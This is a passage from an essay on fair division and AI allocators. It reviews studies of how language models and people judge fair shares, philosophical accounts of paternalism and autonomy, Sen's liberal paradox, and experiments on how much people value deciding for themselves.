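| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose the first person gets item 1, the second item 2 and the third item 3. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45, but the third would still rather have item 1. Giving it to the third person removes that envy and leaves the three with 45, 40 and 50. Both solutions have the same total, so the choice is between equality and freedom from envy. Among human respondents, 55.1 percent proposed the equal division and 12.7 percent the envy-free one. GPT-4o proposed the equal division in 8 percent of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet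 and Llama 3 never did. Among the models, only Gemini proposed the envy-free division, in 4 percent of its answers.

The distinction between mistakes and values applies to these models too, so their unequal divisions don't necessarily mean they give equality little weight. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of finished divisions, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude usually picked it as well. Gemini and Llama hardly ever did. The models' explanations showed them handing out items one by one to whoever valued each highly, and often getting comparisons wrong. Failure to construct equal divisions may explain why GPT-4o and Claude missed them, but it doesn't explain why Gemini and Llama passed over the ones on the menu.

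Those models date from 2024, and later ones calculate better, but Han and colleagues found that newer models also differ greatly from people. They compared how people and models reacted to shares that met one of three fairness guarantees of varying strength. People accepted 80 percent of these shares when they saw only their own, and 86 percent when they saw everyone's. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33 percent and 19 percent, respectively. A perfectly fair division of indivisible items often doesn't exist, so a model this strict that negotiates for someone might hold out for one and lose a deal that its user would gladly have taken.

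The standard also changed with the question. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When the models saw only their own share and had to say whether it was acceptable, they mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When they saw every share and had to decide whether to swap, they mostly considered their own payoff, unless the division was already envy-free. Whoever words the question for an AI allocator is therefore partly choosing what counts as fair, perhaps without realising it. Han and colleagues recommend treating the wording as part of the design and asking the model to report which criterion it used.

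### If fairness has a correct answer

These studies use people's judgements as the benchmark, but people could be wrong. Passing over heavy drinkers for a kidney might reflect prejudice, and a model whose choice differed from the majority's might be right. That possibility is easiest to make sense of under moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Suppose realism is correct, one of Ann and Ben's three divisions is the fair one, and an AI system can identify it. Premise 2 would then be true by the standard that matters most. Nobody could dismiss the system's choice as its designers' taste, and Ann and Ben would have a strong reason to take it seriously.

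Even a system that knew everything about fairness might not find a single best division. Perhaps giving Ann everything is unfair, while equal hours and equal welfare are both acceptable. The system could then rule out the first and leave Ann and Ben to choose between the other two. *Who Gets the Kidney?* similarly holds that transplant decisions often have no single correct answer. Fairness might also determine who should decide. If people who share a machine are entitled to decide together how to use it, the system would know that and hand the choice back to them.

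Ann and Ben would also need some way to tell whether the system was right about fairness. A weather forecast can be checked against the weather, but people can test a claim about fairness only by argument and by comparing it with their other judgements. They would learn nothing from a system that always agreed with them, and one that disagreed might be either wiser than they are or defective. If it could show them why equal welfare is fair, they could take its advice and still make the decision themselves. Otherwise they would have to take its word. Failing to convince them would not prove the system wrong, since moving from equal hours to equal welfare would halve Ann's gain, and she might resist a good argument for it. Better evidence would be a record of moral arguments from the system that people with nothing at stake had first rejected and later come to accept. Such a record would take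 years to build, and it would be weak evidence unless those people had been free to go on disagreeing.

If realism is false, and fairness depends on what people value or would agree to, there is no independent truth about fairness for an AI system to know. It could still understand the implications of people's values better than they do. It might notice, for instance, that Ann says she wants everyone to gain equally but keeps defending equal hours. It might even predict what she and Ben would agree to after hearing every argument. But people's preferences can depend on the order in which they receive information, as Brännmark points out, so Ann and Ben might reach different agreements if they heard the arguments in a different order. A system that chose the order would then influence which agreement they reached.

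## What is lost when people no longer choose?

If an AI system imposed the fairest division of the machine on Ann and Ben, they could not complain about their hours, but they might still complain that nobody let them decide. Philosophers have explained this kind of complaint in several ways, mostly by considering people's choices about their own lives. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, describes Fatima, who loves loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warning that she may lose her hearing within a year unless she wears earplugs. It is natural to think the decision is Fatima's because the ears are hers, but nobody has that sort of claim to a shared machine or an office car park. An explanation that works for Fatima may therefore fail for shared resources, and it may also fail for AI if it assumes that whoever interferes has human motives.

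### Personal sovereignty

Joel Feinberg compared a person to an independent country. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, Feinberg (1983) points out that "autonomy" can mean the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, an ideal of character, or the authority to govern oneself, which is absolute within one's own boundaries. Unlike capacity, this authority doesn't come in degrees, so someone who is bad with money has as much right to spend her wages as an accountant has. Evidence that an AI system would choose better than she does is about her capacity and doesn't reduce her authority.

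Feinberg also contrasts sovereignty with the local autonomy that a state can grant to a region and later withdraw. The state keeps the final authority even if it rarely uses it. When people choose to delegate a decision, they are in the state's position, because they can take the decision back. If an AI system had the final authority and let the office settle most questions itself, the office would be in the region's position, even if it felt free from day to day.

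The philosopher Richard Arneson objects to treating this authority as absolute, because rights protect interests and some infringements damage those interests far more than others. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he compares a law requiring seat belts with a theocratic government that dictates almost every important choice in life. Both are paternalistic, but the seat belt law takes away very little self-determination and may save people's lives. Arneson calls it "fanaticism" to uphold the right whatever the consequences, and Sarah Conly, who defends coercive paternalism, gives autonomy even less weight. Feinberg himself accepted taxing cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, although he rejected criminal penalties for harming oneself. If a large enough gain can override the right, somebody has to weigh the two, and sovereignty alone no longer settles who should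 decide.

A country loses its sovereignty when a neighbour takes it over, even if the neighbour is wise and benevolent. The same would be true if an equally wise and benevolent AI took over.

This model is harder to apply to dividing things, because the car park lies in nobody's personal territory. The twelve colleagues might claim joint sovereignty over it, as a nation has over its land, but Feinberg points out that a nation's parts, unlike a person's desires and organs, are people with sovereign rights of their own. Another state may therefore step in to save them from extermination. The four junior colleagues have rights too, so the seniors can't dismiss their exclusion as an internal matter. Still, losing a parking space is far less serious than extermination, and states don't normally claim a right to invade their neighbours over unfair taxes. On this model, a group would keep a good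 deal of freedom to divide things badly.

### Distrusting people's judgement

Other philosophers look for the wrong in the interferer's reasons. *Recent Work on: Paternalism* (Begon 2016) describes Seana Shiffrin's account, on which A acts paternalistically by substituting A's judgement for B's, believing A's to be superior, in a matter that concerns B's interests or legitimately lies within B's control. A can do this without force, for example by refusing to help a friend put up shelves because A thinks the friend ought to learn carpentry and won't do it without a push. A also need not be concerned for B's welfare. In one of Shiffrin's examples, a conference participant interrupts a questioner to put the question more eloquently.

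This makes Shiffrin's account of paternalism better suited to divisions than most. A compulsory rota that takes parking from the eight seniors for the juniors' sake is not paternalistic towards the seniors by Dworkin's definition, but it could be by Shiffrin's. The motive is also easy to find when an AI system decides. Even if the system has no attitude to anyone, the people who install it do so because they think its judgement is better than the colleagues', which is roughly the claim in premises 1 and 2.

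Begon says that few philosophers share Shiffrin's intuition about the conference, and that Shiffrin never explains how to tell what lies within a person's legitimate control. This omission matters most for shared things. No colleague controls who parks where, but each may be entitled to a twelfth of the say, and an imposed allocation would take that away. If the company owns the car park and has merely tolerated the monthly argument, though, they may never have had that entitlement. Peter de Marneffe adds that governments substitute their judgement for citizens' all the time, for example in setting speed limits, and few drivers feel this treats them like children. A parking rota is much more like a speed limit than like hiding someone's cigarettes.

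Jonathan Quong's definition of paternalism is narrower. A must be trying to improve B's welfare or advance B's values, and must be acting on a negative judgement about B's ability to do this well even with the relevant information. The judgement might concern B's reasoning, willpower or control over emotions. Quong thinks such treatment is presumptively wrong because it gives B the inferior status of an adult who can't form and pursue a view of what makes life good.

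The clause about information exempts some AI systems. Players in the chip game could not see what chips were worth to one another, so a system that could see these values would have an advantage that didn't imply the players were less intelligent. But unless the values were confidential, the system could show them to the players. If it still made the decision after that, it would imply that the players could not be trusted with the information. Players who collide in the button game need not be reasoning badly either, since every button is equally good when the others press at random.

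Overriding the seniors for the juniors' benefit falls outside Quong's definition, but it may imply something worse about the seniors, that they are unfair. Quong takes the idea of a capacity to pursue one's own good from John Rawls, who counted a sense of justice as the other basic moral capacity. The seniors might mind being called unjust more than being called weak-willed. An office could avoid accusing anyone by adopting a general rule, applied to juniors too, that people should not judge their own case.

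De Marneffe doubts that the insult is real even where Quong's definition applies, because correcting someone may imply only that she makes the mistakes everybody makes. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that a state does not lower anyone's moral status by acting on a justified negative judgement, and that general laws carry less stigma than interference between individuals because they distinguish less between people. A seat-belt law, for example, doesn't single out any driver as careless. An AI rota that applied one rule to everyone would share this advantage. But if a personalised system rationed one colleague's use of a shared budget because it had inferred poor self-control from her emails, she would have reason to feel singled out.

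### Refusing to be benefited

Jonathan Parry, a philosopher at the London School of Economics (LSE), has proposed a different explanation. According to LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), a summary of Parry's paper, competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they have a right to control the use of their bodies and property. In an earlier talk of the same name, Parry (2024) said this means that when people reject a benefit, others may not cite it to justify what they do. The talk described the wrong as benefiting people against their will, while the 2026 summary describes it as benefiting them without adequately consulting their will, which would also cover a system that never consulted them.

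Parry's view extends readily to AI because it limits what can justify an action, whoever acts. Measuring welfare more accurately would not help an AI system justify its decision, because a benefit that people have rejected would still be the wrong kind of reason.

By extension, people affected by a division can withdraw their own benefits from the argument for handing it to AI, but not anyone else's. Suppose an AI rota would save each of the twelve colleagues three hours a month, for a total of 36 hours. If five of them say they don't want their time saved this way, the case for the rota must rest on the 21 hours it saves the others, along with any gain in fairness. Their objection doesn't veto the rota, but it stops the office from claiming to impose it for their sake. They couldn't do that under a formula that simply adds up everyone's gains.

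Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, tests an earlier version of this view on Tom, a competent adult who wants to end his life over a passing disappointment and knows that he will probably change his mind. Van Oosterum thinks stopping him is justified. On Parry's view, however, Tom's refusal rules out his own good as a justification, and there is no other paternalistic justification. A defender might say that stopping Tom wrongs him but is still right overall, just as it can be right to break a promise in order to help someone hit by a car. Van Oosterum replies that only Tom's good could make it right overall, and the view excludes that. He also finds it mysterious how reasons could belong to people the way cars do, since a reason can be about Tom without being his to control.

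Tom's case is not a serious problem because only parking is at stake, but anyone who wants to keep the power to refuse small benefits and limit the power to refuse large ones has to explain where the limit falls. There is also a practical difficulty, because only competent refusals count, so whoever assesses competence controls the power. Begon raises a similar worry about soft paternalism, where the standard for a voluntary choice may reflect existing mistrust of certain groups. If an AI system could treat a refusal as a sign of incompetence, people would have a right to refuse only when the system agreed with them.

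Groll had earlier drawn a related distinction between weighing people's will and obeying it. He thinks a competent patient's refusal should settle the matter, so a doctor who counts it as one consideration among many is acting paternalistically, even if she ends up doing what the patient wants. An AI allocator that assigns a numerical weight to preferences resembles this doctor, because it honours a refusal only until the gain from overriding it is large enough. David Enoch similarly thinks we may believe, on good evidence, that a friend will misuse a loan, but that the friend's autonomy is a reason not to act on that belief for the friend's own good. Van Oosterum challenges both of them to say whether a large enough gain can defeat a refusal. If it can, the refusal is just a very heavy weight, and if it can't, they are committed to leaving Tom alone.

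Groll's standard fits the case of Fatima's ears much better than that of the car park. Twelve people who each want one of eight spaces can't all have their way, so any procedure, including a vote, has to count or weigh what they want. Each of them could still keep the final word on matters that can be decided separately, such as whether to accept a space at all.

### What choosing is worth to the chooser

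In *The Significance of Choice*, T. M. Scanlon (1986) gives three reasons why people want outcomes to depend on their choices. Choosing helps them get what they want, lets them express themselves, and marks their standing as people fit to choose.

The value of choosing as a way to get what one wants depends on who knows best. Someone ordering lunch usually knows what she feels like eating, but a patient may sensibly let a doctor choose between two similar antibiotics. An AI system that predicted people's wants well enough would weaken this reason for choosing and could even make it a reason to delegate. Each person also has less influence when a group decides, and the four juniors have had a say but still have no parking.

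People express themselves through their choices, and better prediction can't replace that. When a brother and sister divide a dead parent's belongings, she may let him have the piano because he learned to play on it. If an AI system awards him the piano for the same reason, he still gets it, but not as a gift from her. Mill makes a similar point about whole lives in a remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a person's way of life is best "because it is his own mode". The loss is smaller if people can still give things away after the system has divided them. It is also smaller for parking spaces than for a parent's piano, although someone who offers her space to a colleague with a broken ankle is also expressing kindness.

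Whether the twelve lose standing depends on who else loses the choice. If the system assigned every space in the company, including the directors', none of the twelve would lose standing relative to anyone else there. If the directors kept their reserved spaces and their right to choose, the twelve might reasonably see the system as a judgment on them. The juniors might gain standing either way, because they would no longer be reminded of their rank by losing the same argument every month. People can also value being able to choose even if they never intend to do it. An imposed system takes that opportunity away even from those who would gladly have delegated the decision, whereas people who delegate voluntarily keep it.

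A choice can be genuine in form and have almost none of these values. Scanlon, in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, imagines someone on a deadline who agrees to several screens of unread terms to dismiss a software update. An employer that got consent to an AI allocator this way would have a record of everyone's agreement, but the staff would have had little real chance to decide.

### Skill and judgement

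Mill thought that people's powers of judgement, like their muscles, improve only with use. He applied this to shared affairs as well as private ones, recommending juries and local self-government partly because ordinary people learn from them, even where officials would do the job better. By that reasoning, a clumsy division that colleagues work out for themselves can have a value that you couldn't see by comparing rotas. But that depends on their learning something useful from it, and after years of the monthly argument, the juniors may have learned mainly that there is no point in speaking.

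Research on trading, a task close to dividing things, gives some support to Mill's claim. Koralus cites research showing that the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more because they own it, diminishes as they gain experience of trading. They would not gain that experience if a system made all the trades.

Using AI for advice can also cost people skill. *Autonomy by Design*, which Stefan Buijsman, Sarah Carter and Juan Pablo Bermúdez wrote in 2025, collects findings from several professions:

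- Financial professionals reported that, as they relied more on decision-support systems, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided.
- Auditors who had worked mainly with support systems performed audit tasks less well than others with similar experience.
- Doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI systems.
- Students gave one another better feedback with an AI tool. When they lost it, their comments became shorter and more generic.

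The student study shows dependence more clearly than loss of skill, because it did not follow the students over the long term. None of these findings concerns dividing scarce resources, and several predate today's AI systems. But they suggest that advice, the option that leaves people the most choice, can gradually make people worse at judging whether to follow it.

Bad advice from AI is already hard to spot. Radiologists learn to recognise when a scanner is producing a poor image, such as when the patient has stopped holding their breath. AI systems seldom give similar signs that their output is unreliable, and *Autonomy by Design* links this to studies in which users trusted a system too much or too little. A bad allocation may be even harder to notice than a bad diagnosis, because a rota can run smoothly for years while treating the same two people unfairly, whereas a patient who gets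 the wrong treatment may get visibly worse.

Some lost skills don't matter. Programmers may lose some of their ability to write code unaided while producing better code with an AI assistant, and Buijsman and colleagues accept that this can be a good exchange. Office workers who let an AI allocate parking would probably be no worse off if they forgot how to negotiate over spaces. But losing the ability to tell whether a division was fair would leave them much worse off, because then none of them could check the AI's decisions.

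The 2025 paper also warns that people's values can shift without their noticing as they work with AI. If a system favoured people with long commutes for five years, colleagues might come to feel that those people deserve a parking space without ever having heard an argument for it. Human arrangements, such as seniority in the car park, shape values too, but one AI system could have the same influence on thousands of offices at once. Koralus fears that steering on this scale would suppress the decentralised learning that helps people find better ways of doing things. The fishers of Alanya took fifteen years to work out their lottery, but other fisheries could then study it. If one system had assigned the sites along the whole coast, there would have been fewer local experiments to learn from. Koralus doesn't recommend refusing AI's help, however, because people who face growing complexity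 without it may lose the ability to act effectively at all.

### Sen's theorem

An advocate of efficiency might discount all this and concede only that people should have the last word on a few purely personal matters. The economist Amartya Sen proved that even so small a concession can conflict with Pareto efficiency. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considered rules for ranking outcomes for a whole society and asked three things of them:

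- The rule must work whatever people's preferences are.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule must rank it higher.
- At least two people must each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes.

The last condition protects very little. It would be met if two people could each decide whether to sleep on their back or their belly, whatever their neighbours think. Yet no rule can meet all three conditions and always identify a best outcome.

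Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes, and two people, Lewd and Prude. Lewd would enjoy the book but would enjoy making Prude read it even more. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than let Lewd have the pleasure. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) sets out their preferences:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
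|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business, and he would rather read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is Prude's business, and he would rather nobody did, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so that must rank higher too. Whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it. If each man decides for himself, Lewd reads the book, although both would have been happier if Prude had read it.

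The same thing could happen with the empty parking space on Fridays. Suppose a cyclist wants it to stay empty, but would rather drive in and take it herself than let a certain driver use it. The driver would like to park there, but would prefer that the cyclist be forced to drive in and take it. An AI system that pursued every Pareto improvement would take the space from the driver and order the cyclist to drive. Letting each of them decide whether to drive is inefficient by their own preferences, but most people would think that inefficiency well worth accepting.

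The conflict depends on people caring about one another's private choices, which Sen called nosiness. Such preferences are not unusual in a free society, according to the economics website Econlib, but they don't explain most of the waste in earlier examples. The chip traders, for instance, were paid only for their own chips, and they could have gained more without giving up their right to refuse a trade. Sen's theorem means that protecting any choice may require accepting some inefficiency, but it doesn't justify leaving a space empty when nobody wants it empty.

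The main reply is that people may trade their rights away. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd agrees to leave it alone, and both would prefer that outcome. In the philosopher Allan Gibbard's 1974 version of this idea, Prude's right to refuse the book is of little use to him, because if he refuses it, Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude therefore has reason to waive the right, and once he does, the circle disappears.

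*The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023) traces the debate from the first replies in 1971 to a 1996 exchange between Sen and the economists James Buchanan and Dennis Mueller. The science website Mapping Ignorance describes a result by Hun Chung showing that the conflict can return even when a theory allows people to see the same events differently, an approach some had hoped would ease it.

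One weakness of the bargain is that Prude would still prefer not to read the book once Lewd has given it up, so someone would have to watch him read it. An AI system that could do this easily would make the bargain easier to enforce but reduce his privacy. Having a right to trade also doesn't oblige Prude to trade. He may turn the offer down because he cares about deciding for himself what he reads, just as people in some experiments give up money to keep control of a decision. In that case, forcing the bargain on him might not be a Pareto improvement.

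## How much do people value deciding for themselves?

Economists have tried to put a price on the kind of control that Prude might refuse to trade away. This is difficult because people usually also choose in order to get what they want. A colleague who pays £5 to pick her own parking space may do so only because she knows which one is nearest her door. To measure how much she values choosing for its own sake, an experimenter has to make the result equally good whoever chooses, or work out what the better result is worth to her and subtract that from the £5.

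### Separating the choice from the result

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value control apart from its effect on their earnings. A participant acting as a boss could keep control of a project or delegate it to a subordinate, whose earnings also depended on it. The researchers found the terms on which each boss was indifferent between the two options. On those terms, each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes, and the bosses later priced both gambles with no control attached to either. Suppose a boss priced the gamble from keeping control at £10 and the gamble from delegating at £12. Since she had been indifferent between them when the first came with control, control must have been worth £2 to her. A large majority of participants valued control in this sense.

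Running the project also affected someone else's earnings, so the bosses may have been paying for power. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira and colleagues (2020) tested three possible motives in France and Japan: independence from others, power over others, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, but only self-reliance made a significant difference.

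*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) also measured something close to self-reliance. Participants previewed quiz questions, some for themselves and some for a partner, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each. They then made a series of choices between a bet that paid $20 if they later answered a certain question correctly and a bet that paid $20 if their partner answered a different one correctly. A participant who gave herself a 50 percent chance and her partner 60 percent would expect to win $2 less by betting on herself.

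People may bet on themselves out of overconfidence, so the study needed participants' estimates of the chances of success. In the 2012 working paper, 86 of the 108 participants gave estimates. Owens and colleagues calculated that people who judged their chances accurately and cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time. If the participants had cared only about money, their own estimates would have led them to bet on themselves in 56.3 percent of choices. They actually did so in 59.9 percent. The published version reports a wider gap, with a predicted rate of 56.4 percent and an actual rate of 64.9 percent. In both versions, the average participant gave up between 8 and 15 percent of the expected winnings to keep control.

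People accepted worse odds to keep control mainly when the difference was small. When the two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other, participants in the working paper bet on themselves 65.8 percent of the time, compared with 53.8 percent if they had followed the odds alone. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, they nearly always took the better bet.

Owens and colleagues point out that money lost through overconfidence is easy to count as a loss of welfare, but it isn't clear that money given up for control should be counted that way. An AI adviser could reasonably correct overconfidence by showing people their real chances. But participants who accepted worse odds to bet on themselves could see their own estimates on the screen, so overruling them for their own good would be hard paternalism.

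### People who would rather not choose

Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), designed their experiment so that choosing had no advantage, rather than subtracting that advantage. Each participant made ten choices between two gambles for points, which the researchers later exchanged for money. In every choice, the first gamble offered a 75 percent chance of 1,600 points and otherwise paid 600. The second offered equal chances of 600 points or a larger prize, which the researchers varied to find the amount that made the participant like both gambles equally.

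Someone who likes two gambles equally loses nothing by letting another person pick one. The researchers then asked participants whether they would pay various prices to choose for themselves or let an anonymous participant choose for free. Some prices were negative, meaning participants would receive a bonus for choosing. Anyone who cared only about the gambles would never pay to choose and would accept every bonus.

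The main results come from 1,422 people, after the researchers excluded 370 whose answers showed no point of indifference. The table gives prices as a share of the first gamble's expected value.

| Attitude to choosing | Share of people | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 0 |
| Would pay to have someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |
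| Everyone | 100% | 5% in favour of choosing |

The method works only if participants were indifferent, and there is good evidence that most were. Of the 743 who ended up choosing for themselves, 49.3 percent picked the first gamble and 50.7 percent the second, about the split that random choice would produce. But the sums were tiny. Ten points were worth less than a penny, so the average price of 67 points was less than 7p. In a smaller laboratory experiment with Swiss students and higher stakes, the average was 43 points, and the median student would pay nothing.

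A further 195 people could leave the choice to a coin toss instead of a person. The average price fell by half, to 33 points, which suggests that part of what people pay for is not having another person choose for them. AI isn't a person either, but the result may not extend to it, because a coin makes no judgement about anyone. If Shiffrin is right that the offence lies in substituting one's own judgement for someone else's, an AI system that has studied the colleagues' habits may bother them much more than a coin would.

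The experiment also can't show exactly what people were paying for. Freundt and colleagues note that a participant may see an anonymous stranger as a randomising device, so some of those who paid to choose may have been avoiding randomness. Answers to standard psychological questions about control and autonomy did not predict who would pay, so a manager could not easily use a questionnaire to identify them.

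This experiment deliberately removes the first of Scanlon's three reasons for valuing choice, that choosing gets people more of what they want. It also removes most of the second, since hardly anyone expresses much by picking one gamble over another. What remains may be close to the third, a person's standing as someone fit to choose. A sister who gives up her claim to the piano has all three reasons, so the 5 percent figure is a poor guide to how much she values her choice.

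People dividing a car park also decide as a group. In experiments, teams that reached decisions smoothly valued the right to decide much less than individuals did, often hardly at all, while teams that quarrelled valued it very highly. An office that argues at length may therefore be the least willing to accept an outside allocator, even though it has the most to gain from one.

### An algorithm, a stranger or the group itself

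These prices are for giving up a choice, but people may also care who makes it instead. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) paired up participants who had earned tokens by winning a coin toss (luck), counting zeros in a grid (effort) and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent). Each participant saw what both had earned, then chose whether an algorithm or an uninvolved person should redistribute it. If the two participants disagreed, the computer picked one of their choices at random.

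The three sources of income allow for several defensible divisions. Suppose the first player earned 100 tokens by luck, 200 by effort and 100 by talent, while the second earned 100 by effort and nothing else. If all the tokens are worth the same, four common principles divide the 500 tokens as follows:

| Principle | What players keep before splitting the rest equally | First player | Second player |
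|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | Everything | 400 | 100 |
| Meritocratic | Earnings from effort and talent | 350 | 150 |
| Choice egalitarian | Earnings from effort | 300 | 200 |
| Egalitarian | Nothing | 250 | 250 |

More than 64 percent of participants chose the algorithm. To test whether they did so because it was impartial, the researchers varied whether the human decision-maker could have a reason to play favourites, by revealing which painting each player had chosen. Participants preferred the algorithm just as strongly when favouritism was impossible. Players who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were less likely to choose it, perhaps because they hoped a person would recognise that they deserved more.

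After seeing the result, however, participants were slightly more satisfied when a person had made the decision, whatever the division was. They minded most when a division followed no principle, such as giving 400 tokens to the second player in the example. They tolerated divisions they disagreed with if they could see a principle behind them. This agrees with the flower experiment, where players preferred the one-line rule to a neural network that nobody had explained to them in detail. An office that installed an allocator would probably be wise to tell people which principle the allocator follows, even if many would have picked another.

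This experiment compared two outsiders, but the office has to choose between an outsider and its own discussion. Min Kyung Lee and Su Baykal made that comparison in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (2017), using algorithms that mathematicians had proved fair by stated standards. In the first study, about a third of participants thought the algorithm's division was less than fair. Some had trouble turning their preferences into numbers, and others cared about things the algorithm ignored, such as being generous to another member. In the second study, participants rated the divisions their groups reached by discussion as fairer than the algorithm's, though the difference depended on their power within the group and their knowledge of programming.

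These ratings don't establish that the discussions produced fairer divisions. People may think well of a division because they helped to make it, and a quiet member may accept a poor share to avoid an argument. But a proof of fairness covers only what people tell the algorithm. If a member wants a friend to have the better room and the form has no place to say so, the algorithm may give the room to the member instead, and the result would still count as a success.

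People also distinguish between human and machine advisers. Wiesenfeld and Nov offered participants four kinds of advice on health and finance, and participants consistently rejected the kinds that restricted their autonomy. They wanted information and a recommendation from human experts, but preferred information alone from AI. Some people might therefore not want an AI even to recommend a parking rota, although a rota is much less personal than health or savings. In the negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent*, by contrast, people preferred an AI adviser to a delegate.

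People may be much more willing to accept a decision if they have a little influence over it. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes earlier work in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted much better than they did, unless they could slightly alter the result. If colleagues who share parking are similar, they might accept a rota they can adjust by a day or two but refuse the same rota if it is fixed.

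### The same rule, chosen or imposed

How a group gets its rule can also affect whether people cooperate under it, but this is hard to test. If groups that vote for a fine on selfish behaviour cooperate more than groups that have the fine imposed on them, the vote may not be the cause, because cooperative people may be more likely to vote for fines.

Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman dealt with this problem in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010). Participants played a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each can earn more by exploiting the other. They then voted on whether to penalise players who exploited a partner. The computer followed the vote in some groups and decided at random in others. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same penalty, but differed in whether their group or the computer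 had chosen it.

The penalty raised cooperation more when players had chosen it. Part of the reason may be that players learn from a successful vote that most of the group wanted the penalty, which gives them grounds to expect cooperation. Publishing the results of a ballot might then have a similar effect even if somebody else made the final decision. Either way, how well a rule works depends partly on how people got it. Advocates of imposed allocation are probably expecting too much if they assume that people under compulsion will produce the same results as volunteers or groups that chose their own rule.

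For the car park, the effect matters only if the rota depends on goodwill, and only as much as it does. A barrier that opens for eight number plates would enforce any rota, whoever chose it. Without a barrier, the office relies on people to leave a space free when it is someone else's turn, and to say when they won't need their own. The surplus from the empty Friday space depends on this sort of cooperation.

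### When AI acts for other people

Cooperation can also decline simply because people know AI is involved. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study by the economist Fabian Dvorak and colleagues, in which more than 3,000 people played five two-player games for money. In some matches, ChatGPT made the decision for one player. When the other player knew this, trust and cooperation fell in all five games, and both players earned less.

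The players expected ChatGPT to be selfish, but it usually made generous choices. In most of the games, the losses came entirely from people holding back. The exception was a game in which both players had to name the same item from a list, such as a planet. ChatGPT's own choices caused the failures in that game because it seldom gave the popular answer.

When people weren't sure whether they faced a person or an AI, they behaved as they would with a person, and their earnings didn't fall. Players who could let ChatGPT decide did so about 40 percent of the time, and were especially likely to if their partner wouldn't find out. An employer could protect cooperation for a while by keeping its AI allocator secret, but staff would have no chance to accept or refuse the system, and would probably trust the employer much less if they found out later.

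People may contribute less to a shared fund when they know that others might be using AI. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026), groups of four played a game much like DeepMind's investment game. Each player had 20 tokens, and the shared fund grew by the same 60 percent and paid out equal shares. The main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. Those who learned that some of the others in their group might be using it contributed 7.39 tokens on average, 22 percent less than the 9.53 contributed by those who knew that nobody in their group could use it.

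To make up for a fall of that size, a group would need its fund to grow by about 77 percent instead of 60 if contributions stayed at the lower level. An AI system could therefore manage a shared resource somewhat better than people do and still leave them worse off if its presence made them contribute less. The experiment doesn't show that this would happen, because AI did not manage the fund and the players were strangers who met once.

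The same people also played a game in which everyone's return depended on whoever put in the least effort. A player gains nothing by being selfish in this game if the others all work hard, so the researchers expected the possible use of AI to reassure people. Instead, effort fell from 12.62 hours to 10.4, or 18 percent. Both differences only narrowly passed a one-sided statistical test, so the experiments need repeating.

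Some of the players' suspicion was justified. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots how much to put into the fund, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 of 100 attempts. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 and the full 20 tokens in 54. Someone who knows only that a colleague consulted "an AI" has little idea what advice the colleague received.

Other evidence is more mixed. Atella-Suri and Kube describe a 2025 experiment in which giving one player an AI assistant didn't significantly change overall cooperation, though players without an assistant saw their partners as more competitive and less warm. In bargaining, it can matter who benefits from what the AI wins. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), people took turns making offers to divide 100 points with another person or an AI. Points lost value with delay,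 so a player who turned down 30 in the first stage might need 75 in the second to do as well.

People offered more to human opponents than to the AI. As responders, they accepted unfair offers about as often from the AI as from a person. But when the AI's earnings might go to another participant, responders accepted its unfair offers more often and agreements came sooner. If this carries over to allocation, colleagues might be more patient with a system when they can see who gets the spaces they give up. But in all these experiments, the AI was on one player's side. None tested a single system that divides things for everyone, which people might find more impartial or more domineering.

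### What a price can settle

A manager might add up such prices and compare the sum with the total gain from an AI system. Suppose twelve people each have £100 a month at stake and value having a say roughly as Freundt and colleagues' participants valued choosing. Seven would pay £14 to keep their say, two don't care, and three would pay £9 to give it up. The average value of a say is just under £6, so by this calculation a system that brings everyone £8 appears worth imposing.

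| People | Value of having a say | Gain from the system | Net effect on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | £14 | £8 | −£6 |
| Two | £0 | £8 | +£8 |
| Three | −£9 | £8 | +£17 |

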